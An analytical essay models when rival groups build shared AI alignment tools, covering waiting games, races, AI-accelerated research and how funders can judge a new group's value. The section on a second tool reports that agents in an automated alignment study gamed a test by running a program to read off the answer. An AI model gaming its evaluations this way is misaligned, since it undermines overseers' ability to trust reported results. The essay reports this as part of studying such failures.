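Now suppose that W is zero and any group's version suits everyone equally well. Each of n groups can build the tool at any moment. Building takes no time, v is greater than c, and everyone knows all the figures.

*On the Volunteer Dilemma I* (Shapira and Eshel, 2000) illustrates the problem with Richard Dawkins's description of penguins hesitating at the edge of the ice, where the first to dive will find out whether there is a seal in the water. Any one penguin would do better to dive if the others always waited, since they would all starve otherwise, but would do better to hang back if the others always dived at once. When all behave alike, each must therefore dive at random, at a rate that leaves the others indifferent between diving and waiting.

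Let a be the rate at which each group builds, per month. By waiting a little longer, a group puts off a net gain of v − c, which costs it r(v − c) per month. It also gains a chance, (n − 1)a per month, that someone else builds the tool and saves it c. The two are equal when

(n − 1) × a × c = r × (v − c).

The groups' combined rate is n × a, so the expected delay before anyone builds is

1/(na) = (n − 1)c / (nr(v − c)).

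For example, suppose that the tool is worth $1 million to each group and costs $200,000 to build, and that the discount rate is 1 percent a month.

| Number of groups able to build | Each group's monthly chance of building | Expected delay (months) | Chance that there is still no tool after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds at once | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 12.5 | 15% |
| 3 | 2% | 16.7 | 24% |
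| 6 | 0.8% | 20.8 | 32% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 25 | 38% |

A third group adds about four months to the delay. The increase is a third for any values of v, c and r, because the delay is proportional to (n − 1)/n, which rises from a half to two-thirds. The third group sometimes builds the tool itself, but its presence halves the rate at which each of the other two builds it.

This leaves none of the groups worse off. Each is always willing to build at once for a gain of v − c, so its expected gain is $800,000 no matter how many other groups there are. Shapira and Eshel prove a similar result for their players, whose chance of survival doesn't depend on the size of the group. The longer wait exactly offsets the smaller chance of having to pay.

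People who use the tool but couldn't have built it do lose. If the tool is worth a total of $50,000 a month to them, the third group costs them about $208,000 on average, more than the tool costs to build.

The number of groups also matters when they can choose only once. In a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone decides at the same moment whether to act. If all behave alike, the chance that nobody acts is (c/v)^(n/(n − 1)). In the example, that chance is 4 percent with two groups and 9 percent with three, and it approaches 20 percent as the number of groups grows. *Let George Do It* connects Diekmann's game with the economist Mancur Olson's earlier claim that larger groups are less likely to provide even a small amount of something all their members want.

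The delay depends on how urgent the tool is and how much it costs to build. Two groups would take 12.5 months on average to produce it if each month's delay reduced its value by 1 percent, but only 2.5 months if the reduction were 5 percent. At 1 percent, they would take 50 months if building cost half of what the tool was worth to each group. If the builder received credit or funding worth $150,000, its net cost would be only $50,000 and the delay would fall from 12.5 months to 2.6. A reward above $200,000 would exceed the cost of building, so the groups would race.

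Groups can also race each other while their members wait for one another. In Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg's *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, the first person to make a sacrifice wins a prize for their whole group. More competition between groups reduces delay, but members of a larger group are more reluctant to act. Two AI companies might each want their own evaluation software to become the standard, while the teams inside each company wait for one another to write it.

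The formula doesn't apply to tools that cost more than they are worth to any single group. If ten groups each value a tool at $150,000 and it costs $200,000, none of them will build it, although it is worth $1.5 million to them together. A funder who pays for such a tool isn't replacing a group that would have built it anyway.

### When the groups are not identical

The prediction that more groups mean more delay is less secure than the formula suggests. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that, even with identical groups, the game has other equilibria in which one particular group builds immediately and the rest rely on it. A field with a recognized toolmaker might be in such an equilibrium.

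They also show that a time limit can settle who builds. Suppose two groups need a tool for the next 36 months. Building it costs $200,000, and it saves group A $20,000 a month and group B $15,000. Ignoring discounting, building is worthwhile for A only if at least 10 months remain, and for B only if at least 13.3 months remain. After month 22.7, B would never build, so A would have to. Just before that date, B does better to wait, because it can see that A will soon have to build. A can foresee this, and the same argument applies at every earlier date, so A builds at once.

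In their model, the group that builds is the one for which the job stays worthwhile longest. Other things being equal, this is the group with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. The result holds only if all the groups know one another's costs and benefits and reason backward from a distant deadline. Those conditions seem more plausible for three laboratories that talk every week than for groups that don't know one another.

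*An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) assumes that each group may be unable to do the job and can't prove it, so the others don't know whether a silent group is waiting or unable to help. Each group has a threshold rate, r(v − c)/c, and is willing to wait only if the others together are likely to act at least that fast.

Suppose the tool is worth $2 million to group A and $1 million each to groups B and C, with the same cost and discount rate as in the table above. Each group has a 30 percent chance of being unable to build it. A's threshold rate is then 9 percent a month, and B's and C's are 4 percent. The following figures are illustrative calculations from Kambe's equations.

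| Chance that the tool exists | A and B only | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 49% | 70% |
| Within six months | 77% | 81% |
| Within a year | 89% | 89% |
| Eventually | 91% | 97% |

Adding C makes A build immediately whenever it can. When A had only B to wait for, it could expect B to act at a rate of 9 percent a month, just enough to make waiting worthwhile. Once B can also wait for C, B and C act at a combined rate of only 8 percent a month, which is too low for A to wait. Kambe finds more generally that a newcomer raises the chance that someone volunteers immediately, even if the newcomer is likely to hold back at first.

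So the same logic that lengthens the delay among identical groups can shorten it when one group wants the tool much more than the others. *Multiplayer War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Information* (Li and Zhang, 2023) reaches a related conclusion for groups that don't know how much the others want the tool. One group may build at once, while each of the others may wait at least some minimum time, however much it wants the tool. With many groups, the loss from delay depends mainly on how much the keenest group could possibly value the tool, so a newcomer with a small stake should have little effect on that loss.

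### Committed builders

A committed builder will build the tool whatever the others do, perhaps because the reward exceeds its cost or a grant pays for the work. If the others know about it and trust it to deliver, they stop considering the job, which ends the waiting game. In the first example, two waiting groups would take 12.5 months on average to produce the tool. A committed builder that needed six months would deliver it 6.5 months sooner, even though the other two could have built it instantly.

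A committed builder can delay the tool if it is slow. A group that expects a free tool in D months values it at v × e^(−rD) today, compared with v − c for building its own immediately. In the example, waiting is better if D is less than about 22 months. If a committed builder announced that it would finish in 18 months, the other two groups would both wait, and the tool would come 5.5 months later than without that builder. An announced project that was later abandoned could do more harm, since the others would have waited for a tool that never came.

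Keeping the project secret would avoid this but would duplicate some work. If the six-month builder told nobody, there would be a 38 percent chance that one of the other two built the tool first. The average arrival time would fall from 6 months to 4.8, but in those cases the tool would have been paid for twice.

### How some alignment tools came about

TransformerLens, the interpretability library, looks like the work of a committed builder. Neel Nanda began it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He said he had found the existing open-source tools extremely frustrating when he tried to do independent research. Anthropic had an internal tool for similar work, which influenced the new library's design, but outsiders couldn't use it. Nanda's own need was therefore enough to make him write the library, although other researchers would have benefited too. This fits a waiting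 game in which the person with the strongest need builds first, but it fits equally well if Nanda never thought of waiting.

Evaluation frameworks seem to have started from separate needs and converged later. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built a platform called Vivaria to run its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released its framework, Inspect, in May 2024 and said it hoped to encourage a shared approach to evaluations. METR published Vivaria's code that year but has since moved its work to Inspect.

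In a pure waiting game, METR would have put off building a framework for as long as another group seemed likely to build one. But it had evaluations to run before a suitable public framework existed, and waiting would have delayed them. Once Inspect was good enough, maintaining a second framework would have cost METR money for little benefit. Groups may therefore build separately and still prefer that someone else pay for upkeep.

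The work on sparse autoencoders in 2023 looks most like a race. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers outside the large AI companies posted a paper on using them to interpret language models on 15 September. Anthropic published its own 19 days later, on 4 October. Both papers reported findings as well as a method, so each team could expect scientific credit.

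But some of the outside researchers had shared interim results in December 2022, which a group trying to keep its lead would have been less likely to do. The teams also studied different models. Anthropic trained a very small one for the purpose, while the others used publicly available models. We can't tell from the 19 days between the two publications when either team had a working method, or whether either hurried because of the other.

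### A research harness released in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic released the harness for a set of experiments in which AI agents do alignment research. A harness is the code that gives the agents their instructions, tools and tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe how it works in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Four agents first survey the literature on one problem, such as a model's tendency to deceive. Five others then spend up to 48 hours proposing remedies, training a small model with each and submitting the result to a separate evaluator.

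Anthropic said it released the harness so that others could build on it and use it to align their own models. The company had already built it for its own experiments, so most of the work was done. The release therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to share a finished tool, which takes far less work than building one for others to use. We can't tell from this whether the company would have waited if another laboratory had promised a similar harness.

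The harness also deals with duplication among its own agents. The agents post every result and a copy of the code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranks the methods, so agents can extend one another's work.

A shared harness could have the opposite effect between groups and make their research more alike. In work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98 percent of the agents' proposals used a single published technique. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents different starting ideas from human researchers. This did not improve their results, though separate directions had helped a great deal in the earlier weak-to-strong experiment. Similar ideas may be less of a drawback when the literature already contains a good method that needs refining.

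### Is the field too small for much duplication?

Some people think alignment research has so few workers that duplication hardly matters. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post from 2023, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. It described much of the alignment work as disconnected from real models or unlikely to succeed on systems more capable than people.

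Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different argument for neglect. He expected many of an AI system's alignment properties to break when its capabilities suddenly began to generalize well, and argued that current research proposals paid too little attention to this problem. If he was right, a field could have many groups and still do almost no work on its most important question, so counting researchers would not be enough to detect neglect.

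A more detailed count suggests that the answer varies by topic. In a 2023 review of alignment research, Gavin Leech estimated how many people worked full-time on each of dozens of research agendas.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time workers, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Working out in full the algorithms inside a model | 80, with a question mark |
| Evaluating models' capabilities | 13 at METR (then ARC Evals) and about 50 elsewhere |
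| Studying how structure forms during training | 10 |
| Studying how language models interact | 4 |
| Detecting when a model tampers with measurements | 2.5, with a question mark |

Several groups could have built the same tool in the first two rows, but the last two may not have had a second group able to do so. The review suggested with low confidence that the kind of interpretability in the first two rows probably had enough people already. The estimates were rough, and the review warned that it probably contained more than ten errors. They are also three years old, so they are better evidence of how unevenly people were spread across topics than of how many groups could build a particular tool today.

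A small field can still duplicate work if its members don't know what the others are doing. According to the same review, alignment research had almost no common knowledge of who was working on what, or which projects people had abandoned and why. Two groups may then build the same tool because neither has heard of the other, or several may leave a tool unbuilt because each assumes someone else is working on it.

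### Telling a race from a waiting game

A group's reaction to news of another project is probably the best evidence of which game it is in.

| | Race | Waiting game | Separate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group learns that another has started building | It hurries, or gives up a prize it wanted | It gladly stops and plans to use the other's tool | It carries on at much the same pace |
| Groups have unfinished work | They keep it private | They would happily hand it over to someone willing to finish | They share it when convenient |
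| One group releases its tool | The others try to save some credit | The others adopt it and stop | The others keep their own until switching is cheaper |

A group that drops a project after a rival's announcement could have been in either a race or a waiting game, so an observer also has to know whether it was disappointed. A racing group loses the credit it had hoped for, while a waiting group saves the money it would have spent on building the tool. Grant applications and internal plans might show which kind of group it was, if they include its reasons for wanting to build.

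Release dates are the easiest facts to find but are of little use alone. A measure of delay has to start from when a group first wanted the tool and could have built it, but a public code repository begins only after someone has decided to act. For TransformerLens, it would help to know whether anyone else was planning a similar library in 2022 and dropped it. For Inspect and Vivaria, it would help to know when each team learned of the other's framework and what that team then changed.

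Tools that nobody has built are the hardest cases to study. A researcher could ask groups what software they have wanted for more than a year, what it would cost them to write, and whom they expect to write it. If several groups named the same tool and each expected another to build it, that would be much better evidence that groups wait for one another than anything in the history of existing tools.

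## How much sooner would one more group bring alignment infrastructure?

Suppose two groups are building the same piece of alignment infrastructure and a third is deciding whether to build it too. It might be an automated auditor, a program that questions a language model at length and records where it deceives or flatters its users. Petri, which Anthropic mentions among the tools for measuring such failures, is a real example. Each of the three groups would take 24 months on average alone.

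If discovery is memoryless and no group reacts to the others, the tool is first released after 12 months on average with two groups and after 8 with three, so the third group brings it 4 months sooner. Nobody has measured these inputs for a real alignment tool, so the calculations here illustrate how much each assumption matters and are not estimates of what a new group would achieve.

### Changing one assumption at a time

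| Change to the basic case | Arrival without the newcomer (months) | Arrival with the newcomer (months) | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| The others pay in advance and slow down (Loury) | 12 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| The others pay until someone wins and speed up (Lee and Wilde) | 12 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| The newcomer works at half speed | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Any group needs between 9 and 15 months | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
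| The newcomer has an even chance of displacing a group | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Both other groups stop when the newcomer announces its project | 12 | 24 | −12 |

The figures for Loury and for Lee and Wilde come from the earlier square-root example. A funder who expected the existing groups to slow down when they would speed up, or the reverse, would be off by less than two months.

A newcomer working at half speed finishes first only one time in five, but when it does, it is 12 months ahead on average. It therefore brings the result forward by 2.4 months on average, so an inexperienced team can be worth funding if nobody else reacts to it.

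Predictable work, as in the earlier engineering example, reduces the gain much more, because the groups' finishing times vary little and not because the schedule is shorter. If every group needed between 21 and 27 months, the average would be 24 months, as in the basic case, but a third group would still save only half a month.

If the newcomer has an even chance of displacing one of the other two groups, then half the time three groups race and the result comes 4 months sooner. The rest of the time only two groups race, as they would have anyway, so the average gain is 2 months.

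The 12-month loss comes from a waiting game, in which both existing groups stop as soon as the newcomer announces its project. If both stop with probability q and otherwise neither reacts, the expected gain is 4 − 16q months, so the announcement does more harm than good if q is above one in four.

The effects don't simply add up when several assumptions change together. Suppose the newcomer works at half speed and has an even chance of displacing a group. If it displaces nobody, it saves 2.4 months. If it displaces a group, the remaining group and the newcomer need 16 months, 4 months longer than the original two would have taken. On average, the newcomer delays the result by 0.8 months, although either problem alone would leave a gain of at least 2 months.

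### When AI does part of the work

If AI labour makes every group four times as fast, two groups need 3 months and three groups need 2, so the newcomer saves 1 month instead of 4. The potential harm also falls to a quarter. If both other groups stop, the delay is 3 months instead of 12.

AI may speed up only some of the work. If it does half of a project four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a 24-month project takes 15 months. The third group then saves 2.5 months.

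Groups may also have unequal access to AI. Suppose the two existing groups belong to AI companies and work four times as fast using unreleased models, while an outside newcomer using public models works only twice as fast. The newcomer would bring the result 0.6 months sooner. If lower building costs had also attracted two more of the fast groups, making four in all, a fifth equally fast group would save about nine days.

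Working this fast costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Four people using that much every day would spend about $290,000 a month, which a small nonprofit might struggle to afford.

### How far AI speeds up research

The most detailed outside evidence on the size of this effect comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.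 METR credited about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

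The table applies each factor to the auditor, on the assumption that AI speeds up toolmaking by the same amount.

| Basis for the factor | Speed-up | Months a third group saves |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 4 |
| Low end of METR's range for Anthropic | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| METR's benchmark measurement | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic employees' own reports | 12 | 0.3 |

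METR's measurement does not fit this purpose very well. It compares the growth of model capabilities in two periods, not the time people need to build software with and without AI. The benchmark tasks are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

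OpenAI's figures are the company's own estimates of a different measure, how often agents finish a task without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents seem weaker at the work of making alignment tools. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 43 percent for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a rate of 29 percent for building environments to train and evaluate models.

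A success rate can't be converted directly into a speed-up, since someone has to find and repair the failures. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The iXBT article also compares two estimates of how fast frontier models are improving on a general capabilities index. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while the research organization Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17 percent higher, a far smaller difference than METR found at Anthropic, though the two estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

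Laboratories also report how much code their staff produce, which can rise much faster than research output. In July, METR (2026) published an analysis of what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies. Its formula for the overall gain to a researcher is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where g is the speed-up in coding, β is the weight of coding in the researcher's work, and σ measures how easily coding can substitute for everything else. In the intermediate case where σ approaches 1, researchers keep dividing their time as before and U becomes g^β. If coding used to take a third of their time, eight times as much code would mean only twice as much research. The analysis arrives at a gain of somewhat more than two.

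People also report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of that work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of the increase in value of any group studied, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated the effect before.

In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20 percent longer when they used AI tools. Those tools are now long out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that it had tried again with newer ones but considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The results therefore probably left out the people who gain most from AI. The Decoder points out that a proper measurement would need a controlled experiment comparing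 the same researchers with and without AI.

A factor of about two seems a reasonable starting point for a group inside a leading laboratory, so the third group would save about 2 months. The factor may well be smaller for an outside group that mainly builds test environments with publicly available models.

### From an earlier tool to more research

Having an auditor earlier helps only if people use it. Suppose it raises its users' rate of research by 10 percent. In the 4 months gained, each user does what would otherwise have taken 4.4 months, so the newcomer has added 0.4 months of research per user, or about 12 days. After that, the users would have had a tool anyway. If they take six months to adopt it, the gain is the same, because they would have taken six months in either case.

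With 100 full-time users, the newcomer adds 40 researcher-months. In the basic case this takes no extra work, provided that everyone stops at the first success. In the engineering case, the third group adds 9.5 group-months of work, or 38 person-months if each group has four members, and gains each user 0.05 months. Offsetting that work would take 760 full-time users, more than twice the roughly 300 alignment researchers counted in a 2023 forum post.

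A 10 percent increase in research may raise progress by less than 10 percent. If the extra research runs into the same crowding as extra researchers would, with the exponent of 0.5 from Jones's model, progress rises by about 5 percent, and the gain is 0.2 months instead of 0.4.

A rushed release can cancel the gain. Suppose competition brings the auditor four months sooner, but the first version raises research by only 5 percent until its makers fix it eight months later. Without the race, users would have had nothing for the first four of those months and 10 percent for the other four, which comes to the same total as 5 percent for all eight.

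AI labour changes the amount of research gained from a third group less than it changes the arrival date. If AI makes both builders and users four times as fast, the third group brings the auditor only 1 month sooner, instead of 4. But users now do as much research in that month as they used to do in four, so an extra 10 percent still adds 0.4 months of research at the old rate.

AI might also make the auditor more useful. Anthropic suggests that if agents can run many experiments cheaply, the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from finding ideas to evaluating results. A good auditor might then raise its users' output by more than 10 percent.

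### When the tool has a deadline

So far, an auditor that arrives late is still useful. But it may arrive too late for a laboratory's decision about a particular model, or new models may make it obsolete. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this finding. A tool designed around today's models could therefore soon become obsolete.

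Suppose that nobody knows when the deadline will come, and that it has a constant chance of arriving each month, with an average wait of 12 months. Let H be the groups' combined arrival rate and d the rate for the deadline. The auditor arrives in time with probability

H/(H + d).

With two groups, both rates are one in 12 and the chance is 50 percent. A third group raises H to one in 8 and the chance to 60 percent.

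| Average time to the deadline (months) | In time with two groups | In time with three groups | Increase (percentage points) | Extra months of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 27% | 7 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 80% | 86% | 6 | 2.7 |

The last column gives the increase in expected use of the auditor before the deadline. When the average wait for the deadline is 12 months, an auditor that arrives in time can be used for another 12 months on average, because the deadline is memoryless. Expected use rises from 6 months to 7.2. At a 10 percent gain in research, the extra 1.2 months of use are worth 0.12 months, less than a third of the value without a deadline.

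If the auditor matters mostly because of one decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model, the 10 percentage points are a better measure of the newcomer's contribution than the months of use. A third group raises the chance of success most when the tool and the deadline are likely to come at about the same time.

When the work is as predictable as the engineering job, a third group raises the chance of meeting the same 12-month average deadline only from 40 to 42 percent.

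The deadline may come sooner if AI also speeds up model development. If toolmaking and model development both become four times as fast, a third group still raises the chance from 50 to 60 percent. If toolmaking becomes only twice as fast while the deadline comes four times as soon, a third group raises the chance from 33 to 43 percent, so even three groups do worse than two did before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies ask staff about their productivity gains and compare the answers across teams, such as safety and pre-training. This could help show which case is closer to the truth, though the surveys would still have the weaknesses of self-reports.

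A funder can also set a deadline on purpose, by offering a prize that expires. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, study this in a race like Loury's. The deadline that makes groups work hardest is equal to the average time each of them would need alone at the pace it chooses. If cost is proportional to speed, each of n groups then works at a rate proportional to

(n − 1 + e^(−n))/n².

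Without a deadline, the term e^(−n) disappears. A well-chosen deadline therefore makes each of two groups work about 14 percent faster, but each of three groups only about 2 percent faster, because competition already puts most of the same pressure on them. A funder who sets a deadline has to accept that the prize may go unclaimed.

### What a second tool adds

All of these calculations end when the first auditor arrives. If another group carries on and releases its own auditor, it may be better than the first. Suppose each auditor speeds up research by between 5 and 15 percent, with every value equally likely. The average speedup is 10 percent with one auditor and 11.7 percent with the better of two, provided users can tell which is better and switch easily. Over two years, the extra 1.7 points add 0.4 months of research, as much as getting the first auditor 4 months sooner.

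A second tool may also serve people whom the first does not. If the first automated auditor works only with models that 60 percent of researchers use, a second one for the other 40 percent raises the whole field's output by 4 percent, which adds 0.4 months of research in 10 months. Counting the two tools as duplicates because both are automated auditors would miss this benefit.

Researchers can also use two tools to check each other. With only one test, they might adopt a method with too much confidence. In Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the agents found their best methods on chat tasks, and the researchers then tried the top two on mathematics and coding. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on coding worse. The better method produced no statistically significant improvement when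 the researchers tried it on a full-scale Claude model, although this was an early test of a single idea.

Some agents also exploited flaws in the tests. In a task that required a model to judge whether a program was correct, one agent found it could run the program and read off the answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. A second, separately built test is less likely to have the same flaw, but only if its makers did not copy the first one's design.

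The main drawback of a second tool is that it can split users between the two. Benchmarks are valuable partly because researchers can compare their results with everyone else's. Suppose that half of the auditor's 10 percent benefit comes from using it and the other half depends on how many colleagues use the same auditor. If a second, equally good auditor takes half the users, everyone's benefit falls to 7.5 percent. After 16 months, this loss would cancel the 0.4 months of research that the third group added by bringing the first auditor sooner. A converter between the two formats, or an agreement to report results from both, would avoid much of this loss.

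Tools also keep changing after their first release. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced Petri 2.0 in January 2026, with new scenarios and better ways to counter models' awareness of being tested. A group that arrives too late to build the first version may still maintain the tool, but the first version's release date doesn't reflect that work.

### What to find out before funding another group

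The table ranks the inputs by how much each one changes the answer in this example when the others stay at their basic-case values.

| Input | Values compared | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the other groups continue | Both stop, or both carry on | −12 to 4 |
| How many other groups are really at work | Five, or one | 0.8 to 12 |
| The newcomer's speed | Half or twice that of the others | 2.4 to 6 |
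| How widely completion times vary | A six-month window, or memoryless | 0.5 to 4 |
| How much AI speeds everyone up | Four times, or not at all | 1 to 4 |
| Whether the others change their pace | They slow down, or speed up | 3.5 to 5.3 |

Other values could change the order, but the first two inputs are well ahead of the rest. A funder can ask the existing groups what they would do if someone else promised to deliver the tool. Groups that hope for a grant have a reason to say they would carry on, so their budgets and hiring plans may be better evidence than their answers.

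A funder who cares more about research than dates also needs an estimate of how much the tool would help its users, which could matter as much as anything in the table. If the auditor raised research by 1 percent instead of 10 percent, every research gain would be a tenth as large. A small trial with a rough prototype might settle how much the tool helps before anyone pays for a third group.

The other groups are hard to count because some are not publicly known. If two unseen groups are also building the auditor, the newcomer is the fifth group, not the third, and saves 1.2 months instead of 4. Counting a group that has stopped causes a larger error. If one of the two known projects has quietly ended, the newcomer is the second group and saves 12 months.

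When the number of groups is uncertain, a funder should average the months gained, not the number of groups. If zero and two unseen groups are equally likely, the expected gain is 2.6 months, the average of 4 months with none and 1.2 months with two. Using the average number of unseen groups, one, would understate the gain at 2 months.

Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of how many groups are missing. Suppose that likely users of the auditor name two groups building one, funders also name two, and only one group appears on both lists. The funders' list then includes half of the groups the users named. If it also includes half of all groups, there are four in total, one of which is on neither list. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by several groups. It is also too low if the same well-known groups tend to appear on every list.

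Neither list is likely to include projects inside AI companies, and there may be more of these than before. OpenAI says that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026. Companies also have reasons to keep useful tools to themselves. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in METR's report by saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. An auditor that stays inside one company doesn't help outside users, so a funder should count such a project as a competitor only if the company is likely to release the result.
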